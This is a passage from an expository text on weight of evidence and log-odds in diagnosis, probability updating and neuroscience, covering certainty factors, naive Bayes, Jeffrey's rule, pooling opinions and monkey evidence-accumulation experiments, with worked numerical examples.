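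Heckerman therefore dropped the definitions and kept the properties that Shortliffe and Buchanan had wanted certainty factors to have. Only increasing functions of the likelihood ratio have these properties, as with his axioms for belief updates. One such function, which converts a likelihood ratio λ above 1 to a certainty factor of 1 − 1/λ, reproduces MYCIN's rule exactly. For example, certainty factors of 0.8 and 0.5 correspond to likelihood ratios of 5 and 2, whose product, 10, corresponds to a certainty factor of 1 − 1/10, or 0.9. Combining certainty factors with MYCIN's rule is thus equivalent to adding weights of evidence, the logarithms of the likelihood ratios.

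Certainty factors also relied on the independence assumption. Shortliffe and Buchanan wanted each rule to keep the same certainty factor whatever other rules had already applied, so that experts could write rules one at a time. Heckerman proved that this requires the pieces of evidence to be conditionally independent. The requirement generally fails when there are more than two competing hypotheses, as there were in MYCIN, for the same reason Turing encountered when he scored one cipher key against 25 others. MYCIN still performed as well as specialists, but its success is poor evidence that the certainty factors were right. Heckerman cites an analysis by Gregory Cooper and William Clancey in which changing them made little difference to MYCIN's performance.

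### A sum of weights is a logistic model

The sensitivity of a test is the proportion of people with the disease who test positive, and its specificity is the proportion of people without the disease who test negative. A positive result has weight w⁺ = ln[sensitivity / (1 − specificity)], and a negative one has weight w⁻ = ln[(1 − sensitivity) / specificity]. Let xᵢ be 1 if test i is positive and 0 if it is negative. Naive Bayes gives

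log-odds = initial log-odds + Σ [xᵢwᵢ⁺ + (1 − xᵢ)wᵢ⁻]

= (initial log-odds + Σ wᵢ⁻) + Σ xᵢ(wᵢ⁺ − wᵢ⁻).

The last line is a constant plus a weighted sum of inputs, so naive Bayes is a logistic model. A test's coefficient is the weight of a positive result minus the weight of a negative one, so it differs from the weight of a positive result alone, even when the tests are independent. The constant includes the weights of the negative results. For a test with sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, a positive result adds 2.20 nats, a negative one subtracts 2.20, and the coefficient is 4.39.

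Logistic regression uses the same formula as naive Bayes but fits the constant and all the coefficients together, choosing the values that make the actual diagnoses of a group of past patients most probable. At the best fit, the model's probabilities for those patients who tested positive on a given test add up to the number of them who have the disease. Naive Bayes doesn't guarantee this, because it calculates each coefficient from one test's results alone.

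### Two tests, one of which may be a copy

Suppose two tests each have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9. Half the time, the second result copies the first, perhaps because the laboratory reran the same contaminated sample. The rest of the time it is an independent reading, and nobody can tell which has happened.

If the patient has the disease, both tests are positive with probability ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.855. If the patient doesn't have it, the probability is ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.055. The likelihood ratio for two positives is 0.855/0.055, or 15.5. Multiplying the stand-alone ratios gives 9 × 9 = 81.

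| Results | Probability if diseased | Probability if healthy | True weight (nats) | Sum of stand-alone weights (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 0.855 | 0.055 | +2.74 | +4.39 |
| One positive, one negative | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0 | 0 |
| Both negative | 0.055 | 0.855 | −2.74 | −4.39 |

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients have the disease, so the initial probability is 0.10. Both tests are positive for 855 patients with the disease and 495 without it. A patient with two positives therefore has the disease with probability 855/1,350, or 0.63, whereas naive Bayes gives 0.90.

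The true weights are still exactly additive. Each positive result adds 1.37 nats and each negative one subtracts 1.37, which gives the right total in every row. A logistic regression on enough patients would recover these weights. It would also pass the check on totals. The first test is positive for 1,800 of the 10,000 patients, and 900 of those 1,800 have the disease. The fitted probabilities for the 1,800 sum to 900, but the naive probabilities sum to 1,260. Turing's theorem also reveals the error, because the naive factor in favour of disease averages 4.6 among healthy patients instead of 1.

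The fitted weight of 1.37 nats for a positive test is correct only when both results are known. If a doctor has seen only one result, the right update is the stand-alone weight of 2.20. In the same 10,000 patients, 900 with the disease and 900 without it test positive on the first test, so the probability of disease given that result is 0.50. A doctor who used the fitted weight and scored the missing test as zero would get 0.30.

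Taking the tests in order gives another set of numbers. After a first positive, which adds 2.20 nats, a second positive has a conditional weight of only 0.55, because it may be a copy of the first. A negative second result has a conditional weight of −2.20, the full stand-alone amount, because it disagrees with the first and so must be an independent reading. None of these numbers equals the fitted 1.37, although the totals agree.

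McKeigue, in *Quantifying predictive performance using the distributions of weight of evidence*, recommends judging a diagnostic test by its average weight in favour of a patient's true status. Here the first test alone averages 1.76 nats and the two tests together average 2.20, so the second adds 0.44 nats, a quarter of what the first provides. A hospital could compare that gain with the second test's price.

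### Shrinking the crude weights

David Spiegelhalter and Robin Knill-Jones combined the two approaches in *Statistical and Knowledge-Based Approaches to Clinical Decision-Support Systems* (1984), which applied them to gastroenterology. Their Glasgow program for dyspepsia, or indigestion, added logarithms of likelihood ratios and displayed each finding's weight of evidence to explain its conclusions to the doctor. To correct for overlap, they put the crude weights themselves into a logistic regression:

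log-odds = α + β₁w₁ + β₂w₂ + …

Here wᵢ is the stand-alone weight of the patient's result on test i. The regression estimates α and the βs, and each β is a shrinkage factor. If the findings are conditionally independent, every β is 1 in a large enough sample. In the two-test example both are 0.62, which reduces 2.20 to 1.37. Tempering, which multiplies every weight by the same number below 1, would work equally well there because the two tests are alike. A third test independent of both would have a β of 1, so a single multiplier for all three would be wrong.

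For yes-or-no findings, this method is ordinary logistic regression in different units. Its advantage is that doctors can see how much evidence each finding provides on its own and how much of that remains after accounting for the other findings.

Later researchers turned the method into a procedure for building bedside scores. *Comparison of predictive models for hepatitis C co-infection among HIV patients*, a study in Cambodia, kept only findings whose crude likelihood ratio was at least 2 or at most 0.5, fitted the regression, and dropped any whose adjusted ratio lay between 0.67 and 1.5. It then rounded the remaining weights to whole nats and used them as points to add up. *Development of a clinical prediction score for Ebola virus disease screening* describes using the same method for triage centres in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

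Both conveniences have drawbacks. The first filter uses stand-alone weights, so it would discard both coins in the earlier example of two coins that may match. Rounding to whole nats is nearly nine times as coarse as Good's rounding to half-decibans at Bletchley Park. In the two-test example, each positive would score 1 point, and two positives would give a probability of 0.45 instead of 0.63. This rounding matters little to a clinic that only ranks patients against a cut-off.

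A fitted model can still supply a weight for use in another population. McKeigue computes the combined weight of all the findings by subtracting the initial log-odds from the final log-odds. Two positive results raised the probability of disease from 0.10 to 0.63, a weight of 2.74 nats. In a population where one person in a hundred has the disease, the same weight gives a probability of 0.14. This assumes that the tests perform the same in both populations, including how often one test's result duplicates the other's.

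### When a straight sum is exact

The two-test example has dependent evidence and an exactly additive answer, which is partly luck. Let L with two signs be the likelihood ratio for a pair of results. For two yes-or-no tests, the log-odds are a constant plus one term per test only if

L(+ +) × L(− −) = L(+ −) × L(− +).

In the example both sides equal 1. If the specificity of both tests falls to 0.8 and nothing else changes, the ratios become 7.1 for two positives, 0.56 for a disagreement and 0.076 for two negatives. The left side is then 0.54 and the right side is 0.32, so no pair of coefficients can fit all the combinations. The model needs an interaction term, an extra amount added only when both tests are positive, which here is 0.54 nats. Twenty findings have 190 possible interactions between pairs, not counting triples, and few hospitals have enough patients to estimate them all.

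Measurements on a continuous scale have their own condition. Suppose a blood measurement x is normally distributed with variance σ² in both groups, with mean μ₁ in people with the disease and μ₀ in people without it. The weight of a reading is

[(x − μ₀)² − (x − μ₁)²] / 2σ² = (μ₁ − μ₀)x/σ² − (μ₁² − μ₀²)/2σ².

When the variances are equal, the x² terms cancel and the weight is linear in x. Otherwise, an x² term remains. For example, if the disease makes readings more variable, very high and very low readings are both evidence for it, and a linear weight cannot represent this.

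The same cancellation occurs with several measurements if their covariance matrix Σ (their variances and correlations) is the same in both groups. The coefficients are then Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₁ and μ₀ are now lists of means. The measurements need not be independent. If two measurements each have variance 1, their correlation is ρ, and the disease raises both means by d, each coefficient is d/(1 + ρ). This equals d when the measurements are uncorrelated and approaches d/2 as ρ approaches 1, where they become copies of each other.

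A coefficient can even change sign when the disease shifts the two means by different amounts. Suppose the disease raises the first mean by 1 and the second by 0.3, and the correlation is 0.6. A high second reading by itself is evidence for the disease. In the joint model, the coefficients are +1.28 and −0.47, so a high second reading counts against the disease once we know the first. This is because the first reading is then more likely to be high due to factors that raise both readings in healthy people too. A doctor who concluded from the −0.47 that high second readings are reassuring would be wrong about any patient who had only the second test.

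### A screening score that counts each feature once

A recent program returned to hand-set weights and tried to prevent double counting with fixed rules. Li, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video*, used the AI model Gemini 3.1 Pro to list a child's behaviours from three to six minutes of home video. When they repeated the same analysis, 16% to 37% of clips changed label, so they computed the verdict with a simple formula that adds up log-likelihood ratios instead of leaving it to the model.

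The formula covers eleven features of autism. A clear sighting of a feature adds between 0.64 and 1.84 nats, depending on the feature, and a doubtful one adds a quarter of that feature's weight. Each feature counts once, however often the child shows it. Six features concern social communication, such as unusual eye contact and not responding to one's name. Li and colleagues regard these as expressions of one underlying difficulty, so they cap the group's total at 1.5 nats. They treat the other five, such as hand-flapping and fixed routines, as nearly independent and add their weights in full. A total of 1.5 or more is a positive screen.

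Li and colleagues tested the program on 43 children, 12 of them autistic, running it three times on each clip. It was right 86.0% of the time, with a sensitivity of 63.9% and a specificity of 94.6%. A language model that classified the children directly from the same lists of behaviours had a sensitivity of only 47.2% at the same specificity, so summing seems to have helped. However, the sample is small, and the researchers had set the cap and the cut-off using the same children.

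The cap did not affect these decisions, because it equals the cut-off. A child whose social features reach 1.5 nats screens positive with or without it. Li and colleagues confirmed this and found that removing the cap changed the area under the ROC curve (the chance that an autistic child outscores a typical one) by at most 0.008.

The cap does matter for the size of the evidence. The stand-alone weights of all six social features add up to 7.66 nats, which multiplies the odds of autism by more than 2,100. In this group, 12 of the 43 children were autistic, so a child with all six features would have a probability of autism above 0.99. With the cap, the odds are multiplied by 4.5 and the probability is 0.63. The capped figure is surely more sensible, but the trial measured ranking and accuracy, so nobody knows whether it is right.

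A cap is also a crude model of overlap. It counts the combined weight in full up to 1.5 nats and ignores the rest, as if any further feature were a perfect copy of those already counted. Two of the six social features each weigh more than 1.5 nats, so the cap cuts part of the weight of a single clear sighting of either, and a second feature adds nothing. In the two-test example, a cap at the weight of one positive would give a probability of 0.50 after two positives, compared with the correct value of 0.63 and the naive estimate of 0.90. Counting repeated behaviour once is similarly crude, since a child who flaps their hands throughout a clip scores the same as one who does it once. The cap does not apply to the other five features. Their weights sum to 7.97 nats, a factor of about 2,900, but this assumes that they are nearly independent.

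A cap on a group's total also can't correct the individual weights, nearly all of which are estimates. The weight for repetitive movements, 1.84 nats, implies that they are 6.3 times as common in autistic children as in typical ones. In the cited evidence, 96–100% of autistic children and 25–63% of typical ones showed at least one restricted or repetitive behaviour under brief observation, which gives a ratio between 1.5 and 4. Repetitive movements are a narrower feature, so their true ratio could be higher, but the cited figures don't establish this. Experts' estimates do tend to err in this direction. *Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities* (Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 1989) found that experts' probabilities for a medical expert system were generally reliable but often too extreme.

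A larger problem is that the formula has no negative terms. Li and colleagues leave out features the child did not show, which is reasonable because a short video may give no occasion for them, and they call the total a lower bound on the evidence for autism. But by their own equation every omitted term is negative, so leaving these terms out can only raise the total. The totals also fail Turing's check, because a score that is never below zero and sometimes above it gives typical children an average factor greater than 1. They therefore cannot be calibrated weights. Over the trial's three runs, 13 of 36 clips of autistic children and 88 of 93 clips of typical children screened negative, so a negative screen has a weight of about −1 nat, but the formula gives those same children totals between 0 and 1.5.

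Twelve autistic children are too few to fit eleven coefficients jointly. A larger study could start with two shrinkage factors like those of Spiegelhalter and Knill-Jones, one for each group of features, and a constant to account for the missing negative evidence. A second social feature would still add some evidence to the first.

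## Uncertain observations: a cloth seen by candlelight

A doctor can write down that a test was positive, and Turing's staff could write down that two letters matched. We can then ask how probable that evidence was under each hypothesis. But people learn much by looking and listening that they never put into words. The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey made this problem well known with an example in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Someone inspects a piece of cloth by candlelight and gets the impression that it is green, though it could be blue or violet. Before the glance, the observer gave green a probability of 0.30, blue 0.30 and violet 0.40. Afterwards, the probabilities are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05.

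It is hard to say what the observer has learned. "The cloth is green" is too strong because the observer isn't sure of it, and "the cloth looks green" is too vague because it covers countless appearances, some of which are much stronger evidence for green than others. Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, borrows a similar case from the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell. A listener knows that the actor on a recording is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud and thinks the two about equally likely. Hearing the voice raises the listener's probability for Gielgud to about 0.9. Definite features of the sound justify the change, but the listener couldn't describe them or recognise a description written by someone else. Jeffrey thought that people usually recognise faces, handwriting and food this way. In *Decision*, a later chapter, he recalls meeting Mayor Dinkins on Broadway.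 He and his wife became certain who it was without putting into words the sensations that had convinced them.

### Jeffrey's rule

Ordinary Bayesian updating needs a proposition that has become certain. Jeffrey's rule needs only new probabilities for a set of possibilities, exactly one of which is true. If the possibilities are the colours C₁, C₂ and so on, the new probability of any other proposition A is

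P_new(A) = Σ P_new(Cᵢ) × P_old(A | Cᵢ).

*Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting with Bayesian Modeling* (2023) illustrates the rule with the probability that the cloth will be sold. Suppose this probability is 0.4 if the cloth is green or blue and 0.8 if it is violet. Before the glance, the overall probability of a sale is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.56. After the glance, it is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.42. If the glance had made one colour certain, the rule would have given the same answer as ordinary updating.

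The rule works only if the glance does not change the probability of A given each colour, a condition Jeffrey called rigidity. This is reasonable if the glance affects the chance of a sale only through the colour. If the candle also reveals a moth hole, the condition fails and 0.42 is wrong. Jeffrey did not think the rule needed any deeper defence. The formula follows from the laws of probability when rigidity holds and is unjustified otherwise. Observers can always satisfy the condition by dividing the possibilities finely enough (violet with a moth hole, violet without one, and so on), but they must then supply a new probability for every combination, which Jeffrey described as starting over from scratch. *Fine-Grained Evidence* (Yablo, 2026) develops a non-rigid alternative for cases where learning that something is true also changes one's view of how it came to be true.

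The rule does not specify where the 0.70 comes from, but its source matters a good deal when adding up evidence.

### Field's input

According to Wagner's *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*, Rudolf Carnap raised this difficulty in letters to Jeffrey in the late 1950s. The new probability of 0.70 depends on both the glance and what the observer already believed about the cloth. Someone who had thought green very unlikely should not end up at 0.70 after the same glance.

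In 1978 the philosopher Hartry Field proposed a way to separate the two. His version of the rule multiplies the old probability of each colour by a number e^α, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Each colour has its own α, which Field took to express the direct effect of the sensory stimulus. If we consider only "green" and "not green", the observer's odds on green rise from 3/7 to 7/3, a factor of 5.44, so the glance adds 1.69 nats to the log-odds. The same glance would move a second observer from 0.10 to 0.38, and a third from 0.60 to 0.89. With Jeffrey's input, all three would end at 0.70.

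Wagner presumes that Field drew on Good's idea that the ratio of new to old odds represents what the evidence alone contributes. With all three colours, Jeffrey's figures imply these inputs:

| Colour | Before | After one glance | Field's α (nats) | After counting the glance twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.30 | 0.70 | +1.32 | 0.88 |
| Blue | 0.30 | 0.25 | +0.29 | 0.11 |
| Violet | 0.40 | 0.05 | −1.61 | 0.003 |

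Only the differences between the αs matter, because rescaling cancels any amount added to all of them. The glance multiplies the odds on green against blue by 2.8 and the odds on green against violet by 18.7. The factor of 5.44 for "green" against "not green" combines these two factors, so it depends on how this observer divided "not green" between blue and violet. Someone who had already ruled out violet should use 2.8. Observers can therefore share Field's inputs whatever their priors, as long as there is one input for each colour.

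Graphical models, which represent uncertain quantities as a network, can handle uncertain observations with a similar method called virtual evidence. The modeller adds an imaginary observation to the network, connects it to the colour, and chooses how probable that observation would be for each colour. The model then computes the observer's new probabilities, whereas Jeffrey's rule requires them as an input.

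### Two observations in either order

The order in which Jeffrey's inputs arrive can change the answer. If one glance gives green a probability of 0.70 and another gives it 0.50, the final probability is whichever came last, because each input overwrites the one before. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) suggests mixing conflicting inputs and applying them together, but leaves the details for later work.

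The order of observations can matter even when they concern different questions. Wagner reworks a numerical example of Jeffrey's, told here as a story about cloth. An observer gives probability 0.1 to green silk, 0.2 to green cotton, 0.4 to non-green silk and 0.3 to non-green cotton. A glance then sets the probability of green to 0.5, and touching the cloth sets the probability of silk to 0.5.

| Form of the inputs | Order | Final probability of green | Final probability of silk |
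|---|---|---|---|
| New probabilities | Glance, then touch | 0.489 | 0.500 |
| New probabilities | Touch, then glance | 0.500 | 0.452 |
| Factors on the odds | Glance, then touch | 0.489 | 0.500 |
| Factors on the odds | Touch, then glance | 0.489 | 0.500 |

The observer gave silk a probability of 0.5 at the start, so if the touch comes first, "set silk to 0.5" changes nothing. If the glance comes first, it lowers the probability of silk to 0.452, because green cloth is more often cotton, and the touch must then multiply the odds of silk by 1.21 to bring the probability back to 0.5. The same instruction amounts to no evidence in one order and slight evidence for silk in the other, so we shouldn't expect the results to agree.

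Updates that multiply the odds by a factor avoid the problem because the order of multiplication doesn't change the product. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (2018) proves that order doesn't matter for updates that multiply the probability of each possibility by a number between 0 and 1 and then rescale. It also proves that multiplying all those numbers by the same constant doesn't change the result.

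Wagner (2002), in *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity*, concluded that the order effects in Jeffrey's rule had caused "much unjustified concern". Critics troubled by these effects had assumed that the same learning should lead to the same final beliefs in either order, which Wagner accepts, and that the same learning should produce the same new probabilities, which he calls "profoundly mistaken". He represents identical learning by identical Bayes factors, which are ratios of new to old odds. Petersen (2008), in *Comments on Carl Wagner's Jeffrey Conditioning and External Bayesianity*, applies the principle to two people, whose odds must grow or shrink by the same factor if they learn the same thing.

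Wagner proved that both orders of updating give the same result if the Bayes factors match. He also proved that when enough combinations of the possibilities (here, colours and fabrics) have some chance of being true, the results agree only if the factors match.

Odds are essential here, as Jeffrey found out. He had hoped to simplify Field's scheme by using ratios of new to old *probabilities*. In the cloth example, the touch multiplies the probability of silk by 21/19 and that of cotton by 21/23. If we apply these ratios first, when silk and cotton each have a probability of 0.5, the new probabilities add up to 1.009 instead of 1. Odds of any size can be doubled because they have no upper limit, but doubling a probability of 0.6 would give 1.2. Jeffrey worked out a repair but never published it, which is why Wagner wrote the postscript.

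### The same glance again

Daniel Garber objected to Field's proposal in 1980. Suppose the observer looks again at the same cloth, by the same candle, from the same chair. The stimulus is the same, so on Field's reading it has the same α. The second look again multiplies the odds on green by 5.44, which raises the probability from 0.70 to 0.93. A third look raises it to 0.99, so the observer becomes nearly certain of the colour without having seen anything new.

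These figures treat "not green" as a single possibility. With the three-colour inputs, the probability of green is 0.88 and then 0.96, because a glance that gives strong evidence against violet gives much weaker evidence against blue, and blue soon accounts for nearly all the remaining doubt. The probability of green still approaches 1, but more slowly.

Jeffrey's rule avoids this problem. An observer who looks again and still feels 70% sure enters 0.70, and nothing changes. But the observer must already have decided that the second look added no evidence. Looking at the cloth in daylight might justify entering 0.95 instead, and the rule doesn't help the observer work out that number.

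A defender of Field can reply that the second look should get its conditional weight, which is zero if the first look determined the second impression. In practice it may be slightly above zero. Suppose a cloth gives a green impression with probability 0.845 if it is green and 0.155 if it is not, which produces the factor of 5.44. Suppose also that a second look repeats the first impression nine times in ten and is otherwise independent. A second green impression then has a factor of (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.845)/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.155), or 1.08, and raises the probability that the cloth is green from 0.70 to about 0.715.

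A shared source of error can also limit how much evidence repeated looks provide. If one candle in ten gives a light that makes every cloth look green, a cloth of another colour has at least a 10% chance of looking green on all of the observer's looks. The combined factor in favour of green therefore can't exceed 10, however often the observer looks. Starting from 0.30, the probability of green can't rise above 0.81 unless the observer uses a different candle.

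This reply saves the arithmetic, but I think it concedes Garber's point about Field's interpretation.

Field's α was supposed to be a property of the stimulus, but here the first look at the cloth adds 1.69 nats and an identical second look adds almost nothing. The amount depends on what the observer has already seen, much as Carnap said Jeffrey's 0.70 did. Wagner's version avoids this problem because it drops the link to physical stimuli and refers only to learning. Two looks at the cloth are then the same experience but different learning. This is consistent, but it makes "identical learning means identical Bayes factors" close to a definition, and it can't tell an observer how much evidence a second look adds.

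A look's factor also depends on the order of the looks. If one person looks from the left and from the right, and the two views are near copies, the first look gets almost all the weight. The total is the same in either order. Wagner's converse theorem doesn't cover two observations about the same set of colours, so this doesn't contradict it.

Gyenis (2014), in *Bayes rules all*, argues that Jeffrey's rule is a special case of ordinary Bayesian learning if the evidence can include propositions about which the observer had no earlier opinion. Each glance then corresponds to a proposition, and the second has a probability given the first, so Garber's problem becomes ordinary double counting. Jeffrey's listener still couldn't state the proposition, so they would have to judge intuitively how much weight the second glance adds given the first. The same question is more explicit for a modeller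 who uses virtual evidence, because adding two unlinked imaginary observations assumes that they are independent given the colour.

### Other people's opinions

Someone else's opinion is also evidence that comes without the reasons behind it. Kenny Easwaran, Luke Fenton-Glynn, Christopher Hitchcock and Joel Velasco proposed a simple way to use it in *Updating on the Credences of Others* (2016), where a credence is a person's probability for a proposition. Their rule, Upco, multiplies your odds by the other person's odds, which means adding their log-odds to yours. If you both give green a probability of 0.70, Upco gives odds of 49/9, a probability of 0.84.

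Averaging the two opinions would leave you at 0.70. The four philosophers call the extra confidence synergy and defend it as a merit of the rule. Two people who have each found some evidence for green have more evidence between them than either has alone. Upco also gives the same result regardless of the order in which you hear from people, and hearing from someone at 0.50 doesn't change your probability.

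The rule agrees with Bayes' rule if, given what you already know, an announcement of 0.70 is 7/3 times as probable when the cloth is green as when it isn't. That is, the other person's log-odds must equal the conditional weight of their announcement. This is plausible if they started from even odds and their evidence is independent of yours given the colour. When people share a starting point or evidence, the rule can overstate or understate the evidence.

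Suppose two observers both start at 0.30, look at the cloth on separate occasions by separate candles, and each reach 0.70. Each look multiplied the odds by 5.44, so the two looks together should raise the probability to 0.93. Upco gives only 0.84, because it counts the low starting odds of 3/7 twice. Now suppose the observers stood side by side and had exactly the same view. The right answer is then 0.70, but Upco still gives 0.84, because it counts both the starting odds and the evidence twice.

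Both errors disappear if we subtract what the two people have in common:

combined log-odds = yours + theirs − the log-odds on the shared information alone.

The shared information is the starting probability of 0.30 in the first case and everything up to 0.70 in the second. The formula assumes that the rest of their information is conditionally independent. It also requires knowing what they share, and you can't tell this from two probabilities of 0.70. Asking the other person how they know will often help more than a better formula. Even then, Good doubted that the weights used by different jurors could be combined with confidence, because each juror may overestimate or underestimate the same piece of evidence by a different amount.

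A group that wants a single opinion faces a related choice when all its members receive the same new evidence. It can combine their opinions and then update, or update each opinion and then combine them. Suppose one member gives green a probability of 0.10 and another gives it 0.50, and both accept that a glance multiplies the odds of green by 5.44. If they average their probabilities first, they get 0.30, which the glance raises to 0.70. If they update first, they get 0.38 and 0.84, which average 0.61. Averaging their log-odds instead gives 0.64 in either order, because adding the same weight to every member's log-odds adds it to the average too.

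Statisticians call a method with this property externally Bayesian. Wagner (2010), in *Jeffrey conditioning and external Bayesianity*, extended the idea to uncertain observations and found that it carries over when the group states the new evidence as ratios of new to old odds, but not in general when the group states it as new probabilities. Averaging log-odds correctly counts the shared glance once, but it gives only half weight to anything that just one of the two members knows. Upco counts that private evidence in full but would count the shared glance twice.

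### Keynes's other sense of weight

John Maynard Keynes used "weight" differently in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), to mean the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability, whichever way that evidence points. New evidence against a hypothesis lowers its log-odds but increases Keynes's weight. Someone who has never seen the cloth and someone who has strong evidence both for and against green may both give green a probability of 0.50, but the second person's probability has much more weight.

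For some questions the difference doesn't affect what to do next. Two people might both have even odds on whether Good's die is fair or loaded, though one hasn't seen it thrown and the other has seen a thousand throws whose evidence happened to cancel out. A six should add 3.01 decibans for both, because each hypothesis fixes the chance of a six exactly.

An impression's likelihood ratio can change when earlier evidence also bears on how far to trust it. Suppose an observer's impressions by candlelight are either right 90% of the time or no better than guessing, with equal probability, and the probability that the cloth is green starts at 0.50. A first green impression has probability 0.7 if the cloth is green and 0.3 if it isn't, so it raises the probability of green to 0.70. Now suppose the observer has already had ten impressions, five for green and five against. The log-odds of green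 are back at zero, but such an even split would be very unlikely if the impressions were reliable, so the probability that they are reliable has fallen from 0.5 to 0.006. Another green impression then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.01 and raises the probability of green to 0.502.

Conflicting evidence doesn't always make belief so hard to shift. If the observer takes the cloth to a window, where colours are easy to judge, the candlelit impressions don't affect how reliable the new look is. That look should then add the same amount to the observer's log-odds whether they have never seen the cloth before or have stared at it all evening.

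One number can't record all this, and several people have proposed adding more. Jeffrey represented a state of belief as a set of probability functions, which will often agree more closely after new evidence. Good objected that such a set has artificially sharp edges, and in 2003 he suggested describing imprecise log-odds with a bell curve instead. The width of his curve reflects doubt about each of the weights of evidence, which is different from Keynes's weight. When independent weights are added, their variances add too, so more evidence makes the curve wider. For example, nine weights that are each uncertain by 2 decibans give a total that is uncertain by 6. Neither a set nor a curve for the colour alone can distinguish another look by the candle from a look at the window, so the observer also has to remember where the earlier impressions came from.

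## Monkeys and people learning what each clue is worth

An observer by candlelight isn't told how much evidence each glance provides, but experimenters can invent clues, choose their weights, and test whether an animal or a person learns the weights and adds them correctly. Yang and Shadlen (2007), in *Probabilistic reasoning by neurons*, did this with two rhesus monkeys and ten shapes.

### Ten shapes and two targets

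On each trial, four shapes appeared on a screen at half-second intervals and stayed there. The monkey then looked at either a red or a green target, and got a drink if it had picked the one that paid out. A computer drew the shapes at random from the set of ten, allowing repeats. Eight of them had weights of ±3, ±5, ±7 and ±9 decibans, with positive weights favouring red. (Yang and Shadlen wrote these as 0.3 to 0.9, in base-10 logarithms.) The other two, the "trumps", had weights of plus and minus infinity and cancelled if they appeared together. The reward followed a logistic model:

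log-odds that red pays = w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄.

For example, shapes worth 9, 5, −3 and −7 decibans sum to 4, so choosing red earned a reward with probability 0.72. Yang and Shadlen considered the 715 possible combinations too many to memorise one by one.

The monkeys started with single shapes, and then each did about 130,000 trials with four shapes. By the time recording began, monkey J chose the better target on more than 85% of trials and monkey H on about 75%. The proportion of red choices rose along an S-shaped curve as the shapes' total weight increased. Yang and Shadlen fitted a logistic regression with a separate coefficient for each shape. The coefficients broadly followed the order of the assigned weights, though neither monkey had learned the weights perfectly.

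Meanwhile, the researchers recorded from 64 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, part of the parietal cortex. Each neuron there fires more when the monkey plans to look at a particular place, and on each trial one target was in that place. The neuron's firing rose with each shape that favoured this target and fell with each shape that counted against it. From the second shape onward, ten decibans of evidence changed the average rate by about 2.5 spikes per second.

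The colours swapped places from trial to trial, so the same shape could count for or against the neuron's target, and preferences for particular shapes can't explain this firing pattern. The firing also varied with the evidence among trials that ended in the same choice, so it wasn't just a sign of the coming eye movement. If the monkeys had been flipping between two firm plans, the average firing rates could still have looked graded, but the rates would have varied more between trials than they did.

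### A shape's weight before the others appear

The assigned weights define the reward rule for four visible shapes. They do not tell a monkey how far to change its belief when it has seen only one. To find that out, Yang and Shadlen calculated how often red would pay after each partial sequence, taking account of all the ways the remaining shapes could turn out. Since red and green were equally likely to pay at the start, the resulting log-odds are the weight of evidence so far. The amount each shape adds depends on its place in the sequence:

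| Assigned weight (decibans) | Shown first | Shown second (average) | Shown third (average) | Shown fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 5 |
| 7 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 7 |
| 9 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 9 |

Even an infinite trump adds only 10.9 decibans if it comes first, because the opposite trump may still turn up.

A smaller version of the task shows why the early weights are so low. Suppose there are only two shapes, each equally likely to be worth +9 or −9 decibans. If the first is +9, the total will be either 18 or 0, so red is rewarded with probability 0.984 or 0.5. The average is 0.742, which gives the first shape a stand-alone weight of 4.6 decibans. The stand-alone weights of two positive shapes therefore sum to 9.2, but their joint weight is 18.

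The computer drew the shapes independently, but they are not conditionally independent given which target is rewarded. When red was rewarded, the second shape favoured red 97% of the time if the first shape was against it, but only 66% of the time if the first shape favoured it. The fitted weight is larger than the stand-alone weight here, whereas it was smaller for the two medical tests that might be copies.

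It is unclear which weights the monkeys used. In the first stage of training, a single shape set the odds of reward, so a 9-deciban shape was worth 9 decibans alone. A monkey that kept those weights and added them would be right about every complete set of four shapes. But a monkey could also have learned the lower stand-alone weights from the four-shape task. In 2010 Soltani and Wang proposed a model of how this might happen, in which rewards strengthen or weaken synapses until they encode the chance of reward given a single cue.

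The monkeys' choices can't show whether they used the assigned weights or the stand-alone ones. For the eight ordinary shapes, the stand-alone weights are all about 36% of the assigned ones, so both totals nearly always favour the same target. The recordings don't distinguish them either, as Yang and Shadlen acknowledged that a sum of stand-alone weights would produce similar results, and so would the weights estimated from the monkeys' own choices. The neurons tracked something close to a running total, but not necessarily the correct log-odds at each step.

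### Letting the monkey decide when to stop

In *A Neural Implementation of Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (2015), Kira, Yang and Shadlen reversed the order of the random draws. The computer first chose which target would be rewarded, then drew each shape independently from that target's distribution. This makes the shapes conditionally independent given the target, so their stand-alone weights add exactly at every step. Each shape also disappeared after a quarter of a second, so the monkeys had to remember the evidence. They could choose a target at any time.

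The best policy for such a task is Turing and Wald's rule of stopping at a threshold, and the monkeys came close to it. On average, the total at the moment of choice was similar whether they had used few shapes or many. The firing of neurons tied to the chosen target also converged on about 50 spikes per second just before the eye moved. (In one monkey, this pattern appeared only for the red target.)

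Monkey E based its choices on an average of 5.7 shapes and was rewarded on 85% of trials, while monkey J used 2.4 shapes and was rewarded on 80%. A monkey that used one shape per trial could have been rewarded on at most 63% of trials, even with perfect knowledge of the weights. Monkey J chose the target favoured by the total on 97% of trials and monkey E on 90%, but monkey J had less evidence because it stopped sooner. Monkey E's rate of reward over time was 86% of the best possible, and monkey J's was 92%.

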